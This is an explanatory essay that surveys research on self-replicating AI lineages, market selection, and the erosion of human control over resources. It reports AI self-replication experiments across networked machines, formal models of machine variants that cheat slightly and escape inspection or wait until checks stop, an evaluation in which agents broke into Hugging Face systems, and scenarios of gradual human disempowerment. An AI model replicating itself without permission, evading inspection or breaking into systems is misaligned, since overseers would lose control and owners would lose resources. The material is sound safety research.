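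Boudry and Friederich treat borrowing between lineages as a reason to call AI development less Darwinian. But a population that borrows can adapt faster than one that relies on mutation alone, so this difference from Darwinian evolution doesn't make AI development safer.

TechRadar reports the paper's warning that an efficient replicator would eventually divert resources humans need to survive, since people and AI systems already share energy and computing power. Humanity's share of resources could then shrink even if humans sold nothing, because agents would be using what humans still legally owned. The three researchers therefore want humans to keep absolute, centralised control over AI reproduction, which is much stricter than a tax or quota on copies.

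Boudry replied in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette. He agreed that people who worry about AI pay too little attention to evolution, and he found the contrast between breeders and ecosystems similar to his own distinction between domestic and feral systems. He also explained that feral replicators would be hard to remove because every attempt to destroy them spares those best at evading it. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox. He disagreed with the paper about timing and thought the danger was further off than it suggested.

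In July, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered Boudry's similar commentary in the same journal. It argues that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders have to judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. For example, if a failure occurs once in a million tasks, a developer who tests 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If a million copies each do one task a day, the failure will happen about once a day.

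This is their best point against Boudry because it applies even while humans control every copy. They also argue that governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since that range includes the collapse of society. That argument doesn't show how likely the outcome is, so it can't settle a disagreement about timing.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to make the disagreement easier to test. Assessors would check whether a system can create new instances, pass on changes, generate variation and act on the outside world, and whether it can be subject to selection. Developers of powerful agents would record the lineage of everything an agent can inherit, including its instructions, memories and tools.

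### A market that made agents worse at arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied selection by a market in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers' program replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were a reworded version of a successful agent's. The agents never learned the rules of the market or how well they had done.

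In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right four times in five to break even. In another, wrong answers were free, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. For comparison, the researchers ran a version without money, in which the program removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times, and the table gives the averages.

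| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for tokens rewarded only brevity, and agents that wrote less also calculated worse, so accuracy collapsed. One surviving set of instructions included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened with random removal. Accuracy rose under random removal, but the rise was not statistically significant. It may mean that rewording tends to make instructions more careful, in which case token charges reversed that tendency.

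The experiment falls between breeding and blind selection. People chose what to charge for, but nobody wanted agents that got nine out of ten problems wrong. Real customers would notice such bad arithmetic and stop paying, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. They would have more trouble noticing a change in how an agent treats a stranger's property when nobody is checking. Pilgrim and colleagues built copying, rewording and bankruptcies into their market, so we can't infer from it how often real markets work this way.

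### Can AI systems copy themselves yet?

An ecosystem of autonomous replicators requires AI systems that can copy themselves without human help. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute used a benchmark called RepliBench to test five models on the skills needed to do this. A model passed a task if any of its ten attempts succeeded. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The Institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The benchmark tested the skills separately, and a model that has them all may still fail to combine them.

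*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared these tests with an earlier study that had reported successful copying, and rated the overall evidence as speculative and conflicting. No model in either study kept replicating without human intervention while finding resources and avoiding detection.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes more recent experiments at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, in which researchers instructed models to spread through a simulated network of eight machines. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a large model that anyone can download, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps but made mistakes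 when combining them.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Models that small might run on cheap household devices, where no company could switch them all off. A population of models copying themselves across these devices would probably take days to double. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would become a million in two months, provided nobody stopped it and it could reach enough devices.

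Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers launched the programs themselves, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. His objections are good reasons to doubt that an outbreak is imminent, since a real network would have defences. They cast less doubt on whether the best models can produce a working copy, because the test required them to set one up on each machine.

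A population of identical copies can grow without changing, so even an outbreak would not by itself be evolution. Cadotte writes that evidence of evolution would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. Nolan reports that, in one of Anthropic's results, small models completed a setup task 45% of the time at first, but up to 84% once they could read notes from earlier copies. The later copies had inherited something useful, which is part of the evidence needed. But learning within a single lineage could produce that gain without any lineage displacing another.

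In the arithmetic markets, by contrast, the agents' inherited instructions determined which of them left successors, but the agents could not copy themselves.

### Perfect copies and new variety

If every copy were exact, selection would eventually have nothing left to choose between. This follows from the replicator equation. When each type's growth rate f_i is constant, the average growth rate changes at

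df_mean/dt = Σ x_i (f_i − f_mean)²

The right-hand side is the variance in growth rates, which is large when the types differ a lot and zero when only one type is left. Suppose 1,000 versions of an agent are equally common, and one of them grows 1% faster per generation than the others. That version will make up half the population after about 690 generations and 99% after about 1,150. If nobody creates a new version, the average growth rate can never exceed that of the fastest-growing original version.

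Living things keep producing new types because they can't copy themselves perfectly. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most one mutation per ten billion DNA letters copied in complex cells. Computers can copy much more accurately by comparing a short fingerprint of each copy with the fingerprint of the original. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a randomly damaged copy would pass the check about once in 10^77 tries.

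Selection might even favour perfect copying. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, experimented with tiny language models that replicate themselves. Each model generates a text that serves as its offspring's genome, and the offspring learns the text through training. In one line, 43 of 60 offspring texts were exact, and the other 17 contained fatal errors. A line that made as many attempts but copied its text perfectly would have about 28 times as many descendants after ten generations. Organisms can't eliminate errors entirely, partly because greater accuracy takes more resources, but Hintze concludes that a language model can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, at which point its line stops adapting.

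Exact copying would be a serious disadvantage in a changing world. But after resource saturation, once technology is complete, a lineage may have much less to adapt to, so it could keep one successful design for a very long time. Its values would then stop drifting. This protects humans only if the lineage already respected their property, because exact copying preserves bad values as well as good ones.

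Before then, developers will have many reasons to change their agents, and each change can bring back variety. Retraining is the most thorough change. Hintze's models replicate by teaching their successors, and when one misspelled a word in a part of its text that had no function, all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake, as did all 20 offspring of one of those. Replicating this way still takes too many resources for a large language model. For now, companies retrain the models and decide what to keep, which is breeding in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

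Editing an agent's instructions takes far fewer resources than changing its model. The agents in the arithmetic markets all ran on the same model, yet in the final round they averaged 94% correct answers in one market and 10% in another. A fingerprint of the model would not have distinguished the agents in these two markets. Exact copying can therefore prevent evolution only if it covers everything an agent inherits, including its instructions and tools.

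Experience also makes agents differ. Two identical agents that spend a day with different clients will have different memories, and their copies may inherit those memories. An owner could prevent this by restarting every agent each morning from one checked original, much as Shulman's clans of emulations would restore their police officers. But the results with notes suggest that an agent that forgets each day's experience is less useful than one that learns. A company that reset its agents daily would lose business unless its rivals had to do the same.

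## Can markets or dependence on humans hold selection in check? Two formal models

Owners who can't check everything an agent inherits can still judge it by its work. If buyers pay less for self-serving agents, firms will run fewer of them. Agents might also treat people well because they need people to repair them. Economists have modeled both possibilities mathematically, and in both models the protection can fail.

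### Machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether market prices would restrain self-promoting machines. In their model, firms use machines and electricity to produce consumer goods or new machines. The supply of electricity is fixed, as it would be after resource saturation. Humans own the electricity and the firms, and a firm can unplug its machine at any time. A machine lasts for one period, so the number of machines stays the same only if each makes one replacement on average.

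Each machine runs software with a parameter h, the number of new machines it builds before making anything for people. The new machines run the same software. A machine with h = 1 replaces itself and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods, while one with h = 1.1 makes 10% more copies and correspondingly fewer consumer goods.

Suppose a machine that gets e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output, and there is a total of 100 units of electricity. People can consume the most when there are 100 machines with h = 1. Each machine then gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output, one of which is its replacement. If machines only make copies of themselves, their number rises to 300. Each then gets a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to produce its own replacement.

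| | Machines | Output | Used for new machines | Consumed by humans | Price of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines with h = 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Machines that make only copies | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Humans own all the electricity in both cases. But once machines make only copies, nobody can use electricity to produce anything people want, so its price falls to zero and its owners receive no rent, which leaves humans with no income. In the earlier model with ten landowners, humans always received half of output because the copies produced whatever their employers wanted.

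### Following a slightly selfish machine through the market

Suppose an error in copying the software changes one machine's h from 1 to 1.1. That machine now produces 1.1 machines and 0.9 units of consumer goods with one unit of electricity.

If buyers can tell exactly which software a machine runs, they can refuse to pay anything for machines with h above 1. A firm that runs the altered machine then earns 0.9 from consumer goods and pays 1 for electricity, so it does better to unplug it. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these can keep out every self-promoting variant. Transparency is not enough by itself, because if buyers knew about the difference but still paid 1 for every machine, firms would lose nothing by running the variant, and it would spread.

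If buyers can't tell machines apart, the variant sells for the same price and gets the same electricity as the others. Its line grows by 10% a generation while the others only replace themselves. After about 48 generations, a single variant would have as many descendants as 99 ordinary machines.

An equilibrium is stable, in Ely and Szentes's sense, if no small group of altered machines would outgrow the existing ones. When buyers know nothing about the software, the economy has two kinds of equilibrium, matching the two rows of the table, and only the one with zero human consumption is stable. Adding a few machines with h = 1 to that equilibrium wouldn't raise human consumption, because with a third of a unit of electricity each, they too would make one replacement and have nothing left over for people.

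Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, under which competitive markets in ideal conditions leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The failure is also a problem for the reassuring comparison of AI development to dog breeding, since humans in this economy control every machine's electricity and still end up with nothing.

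### Why small cheats escape

Real buyers would have only partial information about a machine, so Ely and Szentes suppose that buyers see a measurement of how many copies the machine's maker produced, with an error between −a and a. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its reading always lies between 1 − a and 1 + a. A higher reading reveals a variant. If the reading is within the range, buyers assume the machine is ordinary, because variants are extremely rare when they first appear.

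Let G(x) be the probability that the error is at most x. If buyers scrap all the copies whenever a reading is too high for an ordinary machine, a variant with parameter h leaves on average

h G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies. Buyers could not treat it more harshly than this, so its line grows at least this fast.

Suppose readings are accurate to within 10%, so a = 0.1, and the probability density of errors falls steadily to zero towards both ends of that range. A variant that makes ε extra copies is then caught with probability ε²/(2a²).

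| Extra copies | Chance of getting caught | Growth of the line per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | −45% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.095% |

Cutting the number of extra copies to a tenth cuts the reproductive advantage to a tenth, but cuts the chance of getting caught to a hundredth. A small enough variant therefore always gains more than it loses. Ely and Szentes prove this for any continuous error density g by differentiating the expression above with respect to h, which gives

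G(1 + a − h) − h g(1 + a − h)

As h falls towards 1, G approaches 1 and g approaches 0. The penalty becomes negligible compared with the advantage, however small a is, so the efficient equilibrium is unstable and only zero human consumption is stable.

The theorem doesn't specify how long this would take. In the example, the most successful variant gains about 0.5% a generation, so it could grow from one machine in a million to half of them in about 2,800 generations. With readings ten times as accurate, it would gain only a hundredth as much and could need about 276,000 generations. Better inspection can therefore delay the variant's spread for a very long time, but it can't make the efficient economy stable. Ely and Szentes also compare only the equilibria and don't trace how an economy would move from one to the other.

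The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error between −10% and 10% were equally likely, buyers could keep out a variant with 1% extra copies by scrapping every machine with an impossible reading. They would catch the variant 5% of the time, and its line would shrink by about 4% a generation. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming a continuous density. The assumption is reasonable, since very large errors are usually rarer than small ones, but it means their claim about "even the slightest departure" from transparency is too strong.

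### Fingerprints, records and Cowen's objections

In the model, variants arise when software is copied incorrectly. Comparing the fingerprint of each new machine's software with the original's would catch almost all of them, even if nobody understood the software. This is a serious practical objection to the model, but only if machines don't learn from experience and engineers don't redesign them.

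Buyers could also judge whole lineages. If readings have the errors in the table, buyers would learn almost nothing from a single reading about a variant with 1% extra copies. But the average of 10,000 readings from its line would be more than 20 standard errors too high. The model's market never uses such an average, since a machine's price depends on one reading. Buyers could calculate the average if developers kept lineage records of the kind Rana and Singh want, provided that nobody could falsify them.

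In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested three changes to an early draft of the paper. He first questioned constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling every input doubles output. If costs rise as production expands, machines can't simply keep reproducing. The fixed supply of electricity already has some of this effect, since tripling the number of machines in the example raises output by only half. Steeper costs would probably reduce the final number of machines, but they wouldn't necessarily remove the variants' relative advantage, because they would affect ordinary machines too.

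Cowen also wanted a richer set of contracts. As he read the draft, humans' only response to a mutant machine was to destroy it if they detected it. He argued that humans should be able to offer risk-neutral machines a contract that makes good behaviour worthwhile. The machines in the model couldn't respond to such an offer, because h is fixed, but many real AI agents might. Such a contract would be hard to write. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI system's goals to writing a contract between people, which can never cover every situation. An agent could meet every written term and still put its own copies ahead of something the contract omits.

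Finally, he suggested that mutants might reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of humans. A variant that needed less electricity, for example, could displace its rivals and still produce as much for people. The mix of digital lineages would change, but human consumption would not have to fall.

Collective action could be a better remedy than any of these. When machines make only copies, no single firm gains by unplugging one, because the electricity saved is worthless. A government that controlled all the electricity could shut down most of the 300 machines and restart the economy with 100 that it had checked. The model has no government, and each firm takes prices as given, so it is best read as an argument against relying on prices alone.

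### When copies need people to restore them

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us for their existence. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this idea with a model in which AI systems can reproduce but sometimes need human help.

The model counts AI instances, each of which is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard system. In each generation, which lasts from a few months to a year, an instance can act in one of two ways. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making more instances. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its earnings on providing a service to people and the rest on making more instances. "Aligned" describes only an instance's behavior, not its motives. A lineage passes on the share of its instances that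 take the aligned action.

Even when AI lineages depend on humans, alignment survives only if the lineage that pays for it gets something its rivals don't. Suppose one lineage pays to keep human technicians healthy, and the technicians repair every lineage's computers. All the lineages benefit, but those that paid nothing can afford more copies.

Shared failures can provide this advantage. Instances of one lineage rely on the same software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them. Humans may then choose to restore the instances that have been useful to them. In Lo and Zhao's example, an instance normally leaves two successors, an aligned instance leaves 10% fewer, and a shared failure happens on average once every 20 generations. After a failure, humans restore every aligned instance and no others. The table applies these numbers to 20 generations that include one failure.

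| Share of instances that are aligned | Descendants per original instance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 81,000 |
| 50% | 99,000 |
| 75% | 89,000 |
| 100% | 71,000 |

A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the failure wipes it out, while a wholly aligned one survives intact but grows more slowly in every normal generation. A lineage that is half self-directed and half aligned does best, even though none of its instances plans ahead. Because growth compounds, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, which is also what the Kelly rule maximises for investors.

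### The two thresholds

Humans may make mistakes about whom to help, and a lineage may be able to restore some of its own instances. Let p be the probability of a failure in each generation. Let s be the probability that humans restore an aligned instance, and suppose they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Let k be the lineage's own capacity for restoration divided by the human capacity. If humans give no other rewards, the aligned share that selection favours is

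q = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)k/r, where r = 2s − 1

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1, respectively. The ratio p/c measures how valuable alignment is as insurance. The formula then subtracts one amount for human help that mistakenly goes to self-directed instances and another for what the lineage can do without humans.

With a failure probability of 2% and a cost of 10%, selection favours the following shares.

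| Accuracy of human help (s) | Lineage's own capacity relative to humans' (k) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

Alignment therefore disappears if human help is too inaccurate or the lineage becomes too self-reliant. The accuracy threshold is

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + k) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

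which is 85.5% here if the lineage can't restore itself at all. The self-reliance threshold is

k_max = rp/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

which is about 0.20 here if human help is perfectly accurate. A lineage that can do only a fifth as much for itself as humans can do for it already has no reproductive reason to serve them.

These figures assume that instances of a lineage act independently, so some can be aligned while others are not. If all instances always act the same way, a lineage can't hedge against changes in its environment. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, notes that a lineage whose instances all put their task first disappears the first time its environment rewards good conduct instead.

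In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the case where all the copies act together. Selection then favours either complete alignment or none. At the same 2% and 10%, if the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours complete alignment only when humans are at least 99.4% accurate. If humans are perfectly accurate, it does so only when k is below about 0.006. These conditions are far stricter, and identical copies are more likely than varied ones to act alike, though they don't always do so. *Alignment by Socialization* reports that in an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

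Regular payment may work better than rescue. Suppose humans also give the instances they favour a reward B in normal generations, measured as a fraction of an instance's usual earnings. Selection favours complete alignment whenever

rB ≥ c

With 95% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of about 11% is enough, no matter how rare failures are. Humans who live on rent could afford such rewards after growth ends, as long as their property still earned them an income.

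### How growing numbers dilute human help

As digital agents multiply, human help covers a smaller share of them. Suppose humans can restore a million instances after each failure, whatever the total number, and AI lineages can restore 5% of their instances themselves. With perfectly accurate help and the same 2% and 10%, selection favours an aligned share of 15% when there are a million instances. The share falls to 10% at two million and less than 1% at four million, and it reaches zero at about 4.1 million. The fall in humanity's share of the headcount is enough to make serving humans unprofitable, even though neither the technology nor human judgement has got worse.

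Alignment lasts only if the AI population can't keep growing without human help. Lo and Zhao simulated both cases with a failure probability of 5%. When lineages could restore half of their instances, the population kept growing and alignment eventually disappeared for good. When they could restore only 0.03%, failures kept shrinking the population, and alignment returned each time the population was small enough for human help to matter.

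After resource saturation, the number of instances can't rise forever, but the model sets no limit on it. In the example, alignment would survive if the economy could support only three million instances, but not if it could support ten million. However, the formula for q doesn't include an instance's normal number of successors, so if crowding cut that number by the same proportion for every lineage, selection would still favour the same aligned share. The thresholds could therefore hold in a saturated world, even though Lo and Zhao's forecasts of unlimited population growth could not.

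A lineage can also spend its earnings on its own backups. In one of the paper's examples, each unit of earnings that a lineage gives up to serve humans brings nine units of restoration after a failure. If a unit spent on backups brings more than nine, selection switches completely from alignment to self-reliance. This could happen abruptly while technology is improving. Once technology is complete, the comparison changes only if human help does.

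Humans may also free-ride by letting others investigate which AI systems have behaved well. At the 85.5% threshold, people with perfect judgement must make more than 71% of the decisions if the others choose at random. Lo and Zhao treat carefulness and carelessness as inherited types and find that careless people replace careful ones if everyone shares the benefits equally. That is a strange way to model human institutions, because a government could pay inspectors out of taxes so that the work didn't leave them with fewer descendants.

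### Some alignment, but not enough

Even if selection favours some service to humans, the rest of what AI does may harm them more. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises the growth rate of the human population by an amount b and self-directed activity lowers it by d, both multiplied by a weight that increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If humans would grow at rate g without AI, and the largest possible weight is W, they need an aligned share of at least

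(d − g/W)/(b + d)

to avoid eventual decline when AI keeps outgrowing them. If b and d are equal and the weight has no upper limit, the required share is 50%. The most that selection favoured in the table of thresholds was 20%. AI systems could go on providing useful services indefinitely while the human population shrank.

The outcome can depend on luck. In one set of simulations, the required aligned share was 32%, failures had a probability of 10%, and humans could restore more instances as their own population grew. Lo and Zhao show two runs that began identically. In one, five failures during the first human generation slowed the growth of AI. The human population had time to grow, its help became more valuable, and the aligned share passed 32% by the fourth generation. In the other, only one failure occurred. AI became abundant before the aligned share reached 32%, and the human population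 declined towards zero. Humans reached the required share within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

Complete dependence protects humans in a different way. If AI lineages can't restore themselves at all, and human help disappears as the human population does, each failure damages AI more as human numbers fall. The AI population then collapses, and humans recover. In Lo and Zhao's simulation of this case, the aligned share stayed at 20%, which was too low to keep humans growing while AI was abundant, but AI couldn't eliminate humans because it couldn't survive without them.

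Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking parameters, assuming that lineages could not restore themselves. The aligned share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of the combinations. A normal reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. They warn against treating these percentages as probabilities, because nobody knows the real ranges. Making four of the ranges more favourable at once raised the 2.4% to 99.7%. The exercise is useful mainly for comparing remedies, and it suggests that rewarding good conduct helps a great deal.

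The problem could take centuries to become apparent. In another simulation, Lo and Zhao started with AI populations that had become highly aligned under earlier rules, then removed the rules. With AI generations of about six months, the aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, although its long-run value was between 20% and 48%. In a typical run, the share took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years, to come close to that value. People who checked after a few decades could easily conclude that the good behaviour was permanent.

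### Owners, planners and ceilings

The models differ in what humans own and what limits growth.

| | Ely and Szentes | Lo and Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Humans own all firms and electricity | No owners; AI lineages reinvest their earnings |
| Foresight | Firms maximise current profit; machines follow a fixed rule | Humans and AI follow inherited habits |
| Resource limit | Fixed electricity | No limit on either population |
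| How humans lose | Their consumption falls to zero | Their population declines |

Property therefore fails in Ely and Szentes's model even though no one steals it, while Lo and Zhao's model doesn't address whether property would help. If human shareholders received the profits of AI systems, they could decide how much to reinvest in copies, so a lineage's growth would depend on their choices as well as its own conduct. Neither model shows whether courts would protect a landowner from agents trying to take her land.

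Both models also leave out the far-sighted planners that Christiano's argument depends on. People who understood either model could act before the damage was done, for example by rewarding good conduct while AI still needed their help. AI systems could plan too. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) takes a step toward including such planning by letting AI systems design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. A system's long-run success then depends on its whole line of successors, not just on how many it has at first.

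Suppose one line doubles every generation, while another only replaces itself for three generations and then quadruples every generation after that. The first line is eight times as large after three generations, the two are equal after six, and the second is twice as large after seven. An inspector like the one in Ely and Szentes's model, who measures how many copies each machine makes, would find nothing wrong with the second line until the fourth generation. But Harris's model doesn't let AI systems adapt to what humans or other systems do, so it can't represent a machine that waits until inspections stop.

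Both main models also reduce an agent's conduct to a single number, either h or the aligned share, but real traits may change together. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets, the charge for length also ruined accuracy because the two traits had a correlation of 0.82. The researchers suggest testing markets that price both traits. A reward for helping people could likewise change some other behaviour that nobody had thought to price.

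Measurements would also help with the models' other gaps. In Lo and Zhao's formula, the insurance value of alignment is proportional to the probability of a failure that disables an entire lineage, but they found no record of such failures that they could use to estimate this probability.

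## Do greater numbers turn into power over resources?

Ten landowners who share a country with 10,000 copies can live on their rent only if someone enforces their title to the land. Anyone who argues that property rights will protect humans is assuming this enforcement. But if the copies could vote, they could change the law. They could also claim an equal share of public money, or argue that they need the land more than its owners do. Shulman and Bostrom consider all three possibilities and conclude that principles most people already accept, such as political equality and equal access to welfare, would be enough to put human owners in difficulty.

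### Winning an election by copying

If ten billion humans and ten trillion digital minds each had one vote, humans would have 0.1% of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would then entitle the digital majority to control welfare payments and the property system itself. For example, a majority could tax away all the rent from land, leaving the owners with worthless deeds.

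If copies can vote, copying also makes elections easy to buy. Suppose a candidate is a million votes behind and each copy costs $1 a day to run. A supporter willing to copy herself can close the gap for $1 million and delete the copies the next morning. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who makes new minds.

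One change would be to make a mind share its vote with its copies, so that copying itself would not gain it extra votes. This is much like counting each lineage as a single citizen. Shulman and Bostrom defend the change with the same argument they use for limits on reproduction, that humans would adopt some such rule if they could duplicate their bodies.

Vote-sharing works only if officials know which minds are copies of each other, and a company could retrain each copy slightly and register it as a new mind. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) raises the deeper problem that democracy presupposes that people are easy to count. If a mind splits into a thousand and merges back into one later that day, there may be no correct answer to how many voters it was in between.

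Some online organisations already have a version of this problem. Their members vote with digital tokens on how to spend shared funds, and AI agents can hold tokens or vote on someone else's behalf. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) discusses a cap on the fraction of votes that AI agents may cast. To enforce the cap, the software would have to tell AI agents from humans and prevent one participant from posing as many, which no current standard guarantees. The paper also warns that the results might reflect the wishes of the few people who operate the models. In that case, large numbers of AI voters would shift power from most humans to those operators.

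### The same payment for everyone

Let one unit be the cost of keeping a human alive for a year, and suppose a public fund pays out 10^12 units a year in equal shares. The table assumes ten billion humans and a yearly upkeep of 0.001 units for each digital mind.

| Digital minds | Units per mind | Payment relative to a digital mind's upkeep | Share of the fund going to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 100% |
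| 10^11 | 9.1 | 9,100 times | 9% |
| 10^12 | 0.99 | 990 times | 1% |
| 10^13 | 0.1 | 100 times | 0.1% |
| 10^15 | 0.001 | equal | 0.001% |

With 10^13 digital minds, the payment is a hundred times what a digital mind needs, but a human with no other income starves on it. Yet 2% of the fund would keep all the humans and digital minds alive, since feeding the humans would take 10^10 units and running the digital minds would take another 10^10.

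Paying each mind according to its upkeep would solve the problem, but a human would then receive a thousand times as much as a digital mind with the same rights. Officials might prefer to spend the money where it buys the most life. Humans would then do even worse, because feeding one human for a day would cost as much as running a digital mind for 2.7 years.

Equal payments would also fund more copying. A digital mind that receives 0.1 units can support itself and 99 copies, each of which can claim its own payment the following year. Without limits on reproduction, the number of digital minds would rise until the payment only covered their upkeep, as in the last row. Starting from 10^13 minds, that would take fewer than seven doublings. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman think a basic income would need such limits almost immediately, whereas at human birth rates the problem would arise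 only in the very long run.

Landowners could live without the payment, but they would still have to help finance it. If humans owned 60% of all resources and a flat tax on rent financed the payment, they would pay 60% of the money. With 10^13 digital minds, they would get back 0.1% of it.

### Could digital minds deserve more?

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being out of the same resources than a human can. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being in 1974 and called it a utility monster. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seemed to require sacrificing everyone else to the monster.

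Low upkeep alone might make digital minds super-beneficiaries, since the resources that support one human could support a thousand of them. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain could also experience a thousand years of life in one calendar year.

Digital minds might also be capable of greater happiness than humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal affects those chances nearly as much. Engineers could design a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human agony.

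Some digital minds could have a strong claim to resources because they were badly off. If owners replaced each mind whenever a better version came out, minds that could have lived for centuries might die within days. These minds could reasonably ask for resources to live longer.

People who reject utilitarianism can deny that they must give their own property to whoever would enjoy it most. But many of them think public aid should go to those who need it most or would benefit most, which could give digital minds priority.

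Shulman and Bostrom examine several ways to defend a special privilege for humans. One is that states already spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, so perhaps humans may favour other humans. But people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression, and if community membership is what matters, a digital colleague may have a better claim than a distant human stranger. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. Beings with different needs or powers, such as the power to make copies of themselves, could still be treated differently.

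Their suggested compromise gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would get almost everything she wants, and humans could become much richer than they are today. But this depends on how large the total is. In a saturated solar system, ten billion people sharing 0.01% of the Sun's output would each have about 3.8 trillion watts, nearly a fifth of what all of humanity uses now. On a saturated Earth, 0.01% of the fund in the table would give each of them only a hundredth of what a person needs to stay alive, so the same split could kill them.

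The compromise also has to survive after digital minds become much stronger than humans, so Shulman and Bostrom would design most digital minds to support it. To the worry that this consent would be engineered, they reply that programmers can't avoid giving a mind some preferences. They cite the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family as precedents for protecting a minority at high cost. The rhinos aren't an encouraging example, since poachers have killed almost all of the northern subspecies.

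### When governments no longer need people

Digital minds that had no votes, welfare or recognised moral claims could still weaken human control of resources by replacing people at work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that markets and governments have served people largely because these institutions needed them.

Employers pay people because they need their labour, and people spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. Governments need workers to tax, officials to carry out policy and soldiers to fight, so they have reasons to build schools and avoid provoking a revolt. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd also has to worry that the troops will refuse.

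If AI systems do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the army, governments have less reason to serve their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Companies and governments might replace people simply because their rivals were doing so, without any plot by AI systems. People could still vote, but a government that didn't need their cooperation would lose little by ignoring them.

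They suggest that AI systems might outbid humans for land and energy. A landowner who lived within her rent would have more to fear from confiscation than from being outbid. Land stays just as productive when a government drives out its owner, while a surgeon who is driven out takes her skills with her. Confiscation usually discourages investment, because people expect to lose what they build. After resource saturation, there would be much less left to build, and owners couldn't respond by supplying less land. Humans who lived on rent would therefore depend heavily on the government's restraint.

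Taxing AI companies and paying the proceeds to everyone would not restore the balance. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Spreading land ownership widely might be safer, since owners would collect the rent directly, but the state would still decide whose title was valid.

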